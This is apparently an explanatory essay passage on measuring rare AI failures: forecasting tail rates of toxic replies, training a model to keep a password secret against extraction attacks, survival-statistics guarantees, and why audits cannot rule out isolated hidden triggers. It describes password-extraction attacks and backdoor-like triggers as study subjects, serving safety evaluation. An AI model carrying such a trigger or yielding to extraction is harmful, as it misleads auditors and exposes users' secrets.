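In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

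They traced the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only 34% of cases. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the evaluation set lacks a rare, high-risk kind of input, the forecast will be too low. Real messages may be harder to forecast than the questions Jones and colleagues used, because a single model wrote all of those questions from similar instructions.

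Rewording a request can alone also change the estimated rate of harmful answers drastically. In the paraphrase test by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4's estimated rate for one request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can work if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They propose training the model instead, so that its worst failures fall on the forecast line. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made the model much less likely to reveal them.

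This approach can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Training also needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds. It worked on new examples of the types of attack already in the training data, so it offers no assurance about a trigger that nobody has thought of.

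A sample that misses every trigger gives the same scores whether or not the model has the defect. If the triggers make up less than about 3/*m* of use, more than 5% of samples of *m* questions will miss them all. Graded scores therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the rule of three unless the examiners assume that the model has no isolated triggers.

### Forecasts, bounds and predictions

Even without isolated triggers, a forecast lacks the guarantee of a confidence bound. A 95% upper bound is too low in at most 5% of audits, but the forecasts from Jones and colleagues were too low in 34% of cases, as one might expect of a best guess. Schwarzer and Niekum show that some error remains even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the line depends on a handful of scores that vary by chance. A developer can add a safety margin based on past errors, but that assumes the next forecast will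 err in the same way.

Davidov and colleagues offer a method with a guarantee. For each prompt, it predicts a number of answers that the model will probably give before the first unsafe one. The developer chooses how often this prediction has to be right, such as for 90% of future prompts.

The developer first trains a second model to predict how many attempts each prompt will take to produce an unsafe answer. These predictions may be poor, so the developer checks them against a separate set of calibration prompts. The main model answers some of these repeatedly, up to a limit, and a grader looks for the first unsafe answer. Many prompts reach the limit without one, just as many patients are still alive when a medical trial ends, so Davidov and colleagues use statistics developed for survival times. They adjust the predictions until the estimated share that are too high is no more than 10%.

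The guarantee holds even if the second model predicts badly, because poor predictions only make the result less useful. After allowing for chance in the calibration set, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the predictions are right for at least 87% of future prompts if there are about 20,000 calibration prompts, provided the developer can sample each one as often as the method requires. With 300 prompts, the guaranteed share falls to 64%.

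In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the predictions were right for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget. The experiment needed about 30 million answers, so an automatic classifier judged whether each one was toxic. Davidov and colleagues capped the predictions below 2,400 answers, so they didn't test claims about much longer safe runs.

The guarantee applies to the average over all prompts. It would still hold if the predictions were wrong for every medical emergency, since emergencies make up only 0.1% of use and 10% of the predictions may be wrong. A developer also can't pick out the prompts with the longest predicted safe runs and assume that 90% of those predictions are right.

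This guarantee still holds if there is an isolated trigger, but only because a trigger that appears once in 10,000 uses falls well within the permitted 10%. To rule out such a trigger, the developer would have to show that fewer than 1 prediction in 10,000 is wrong. Even if the developer predicted only that the model's first answer to each prompt would be safe, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure, as many as an ordinary audit would need.
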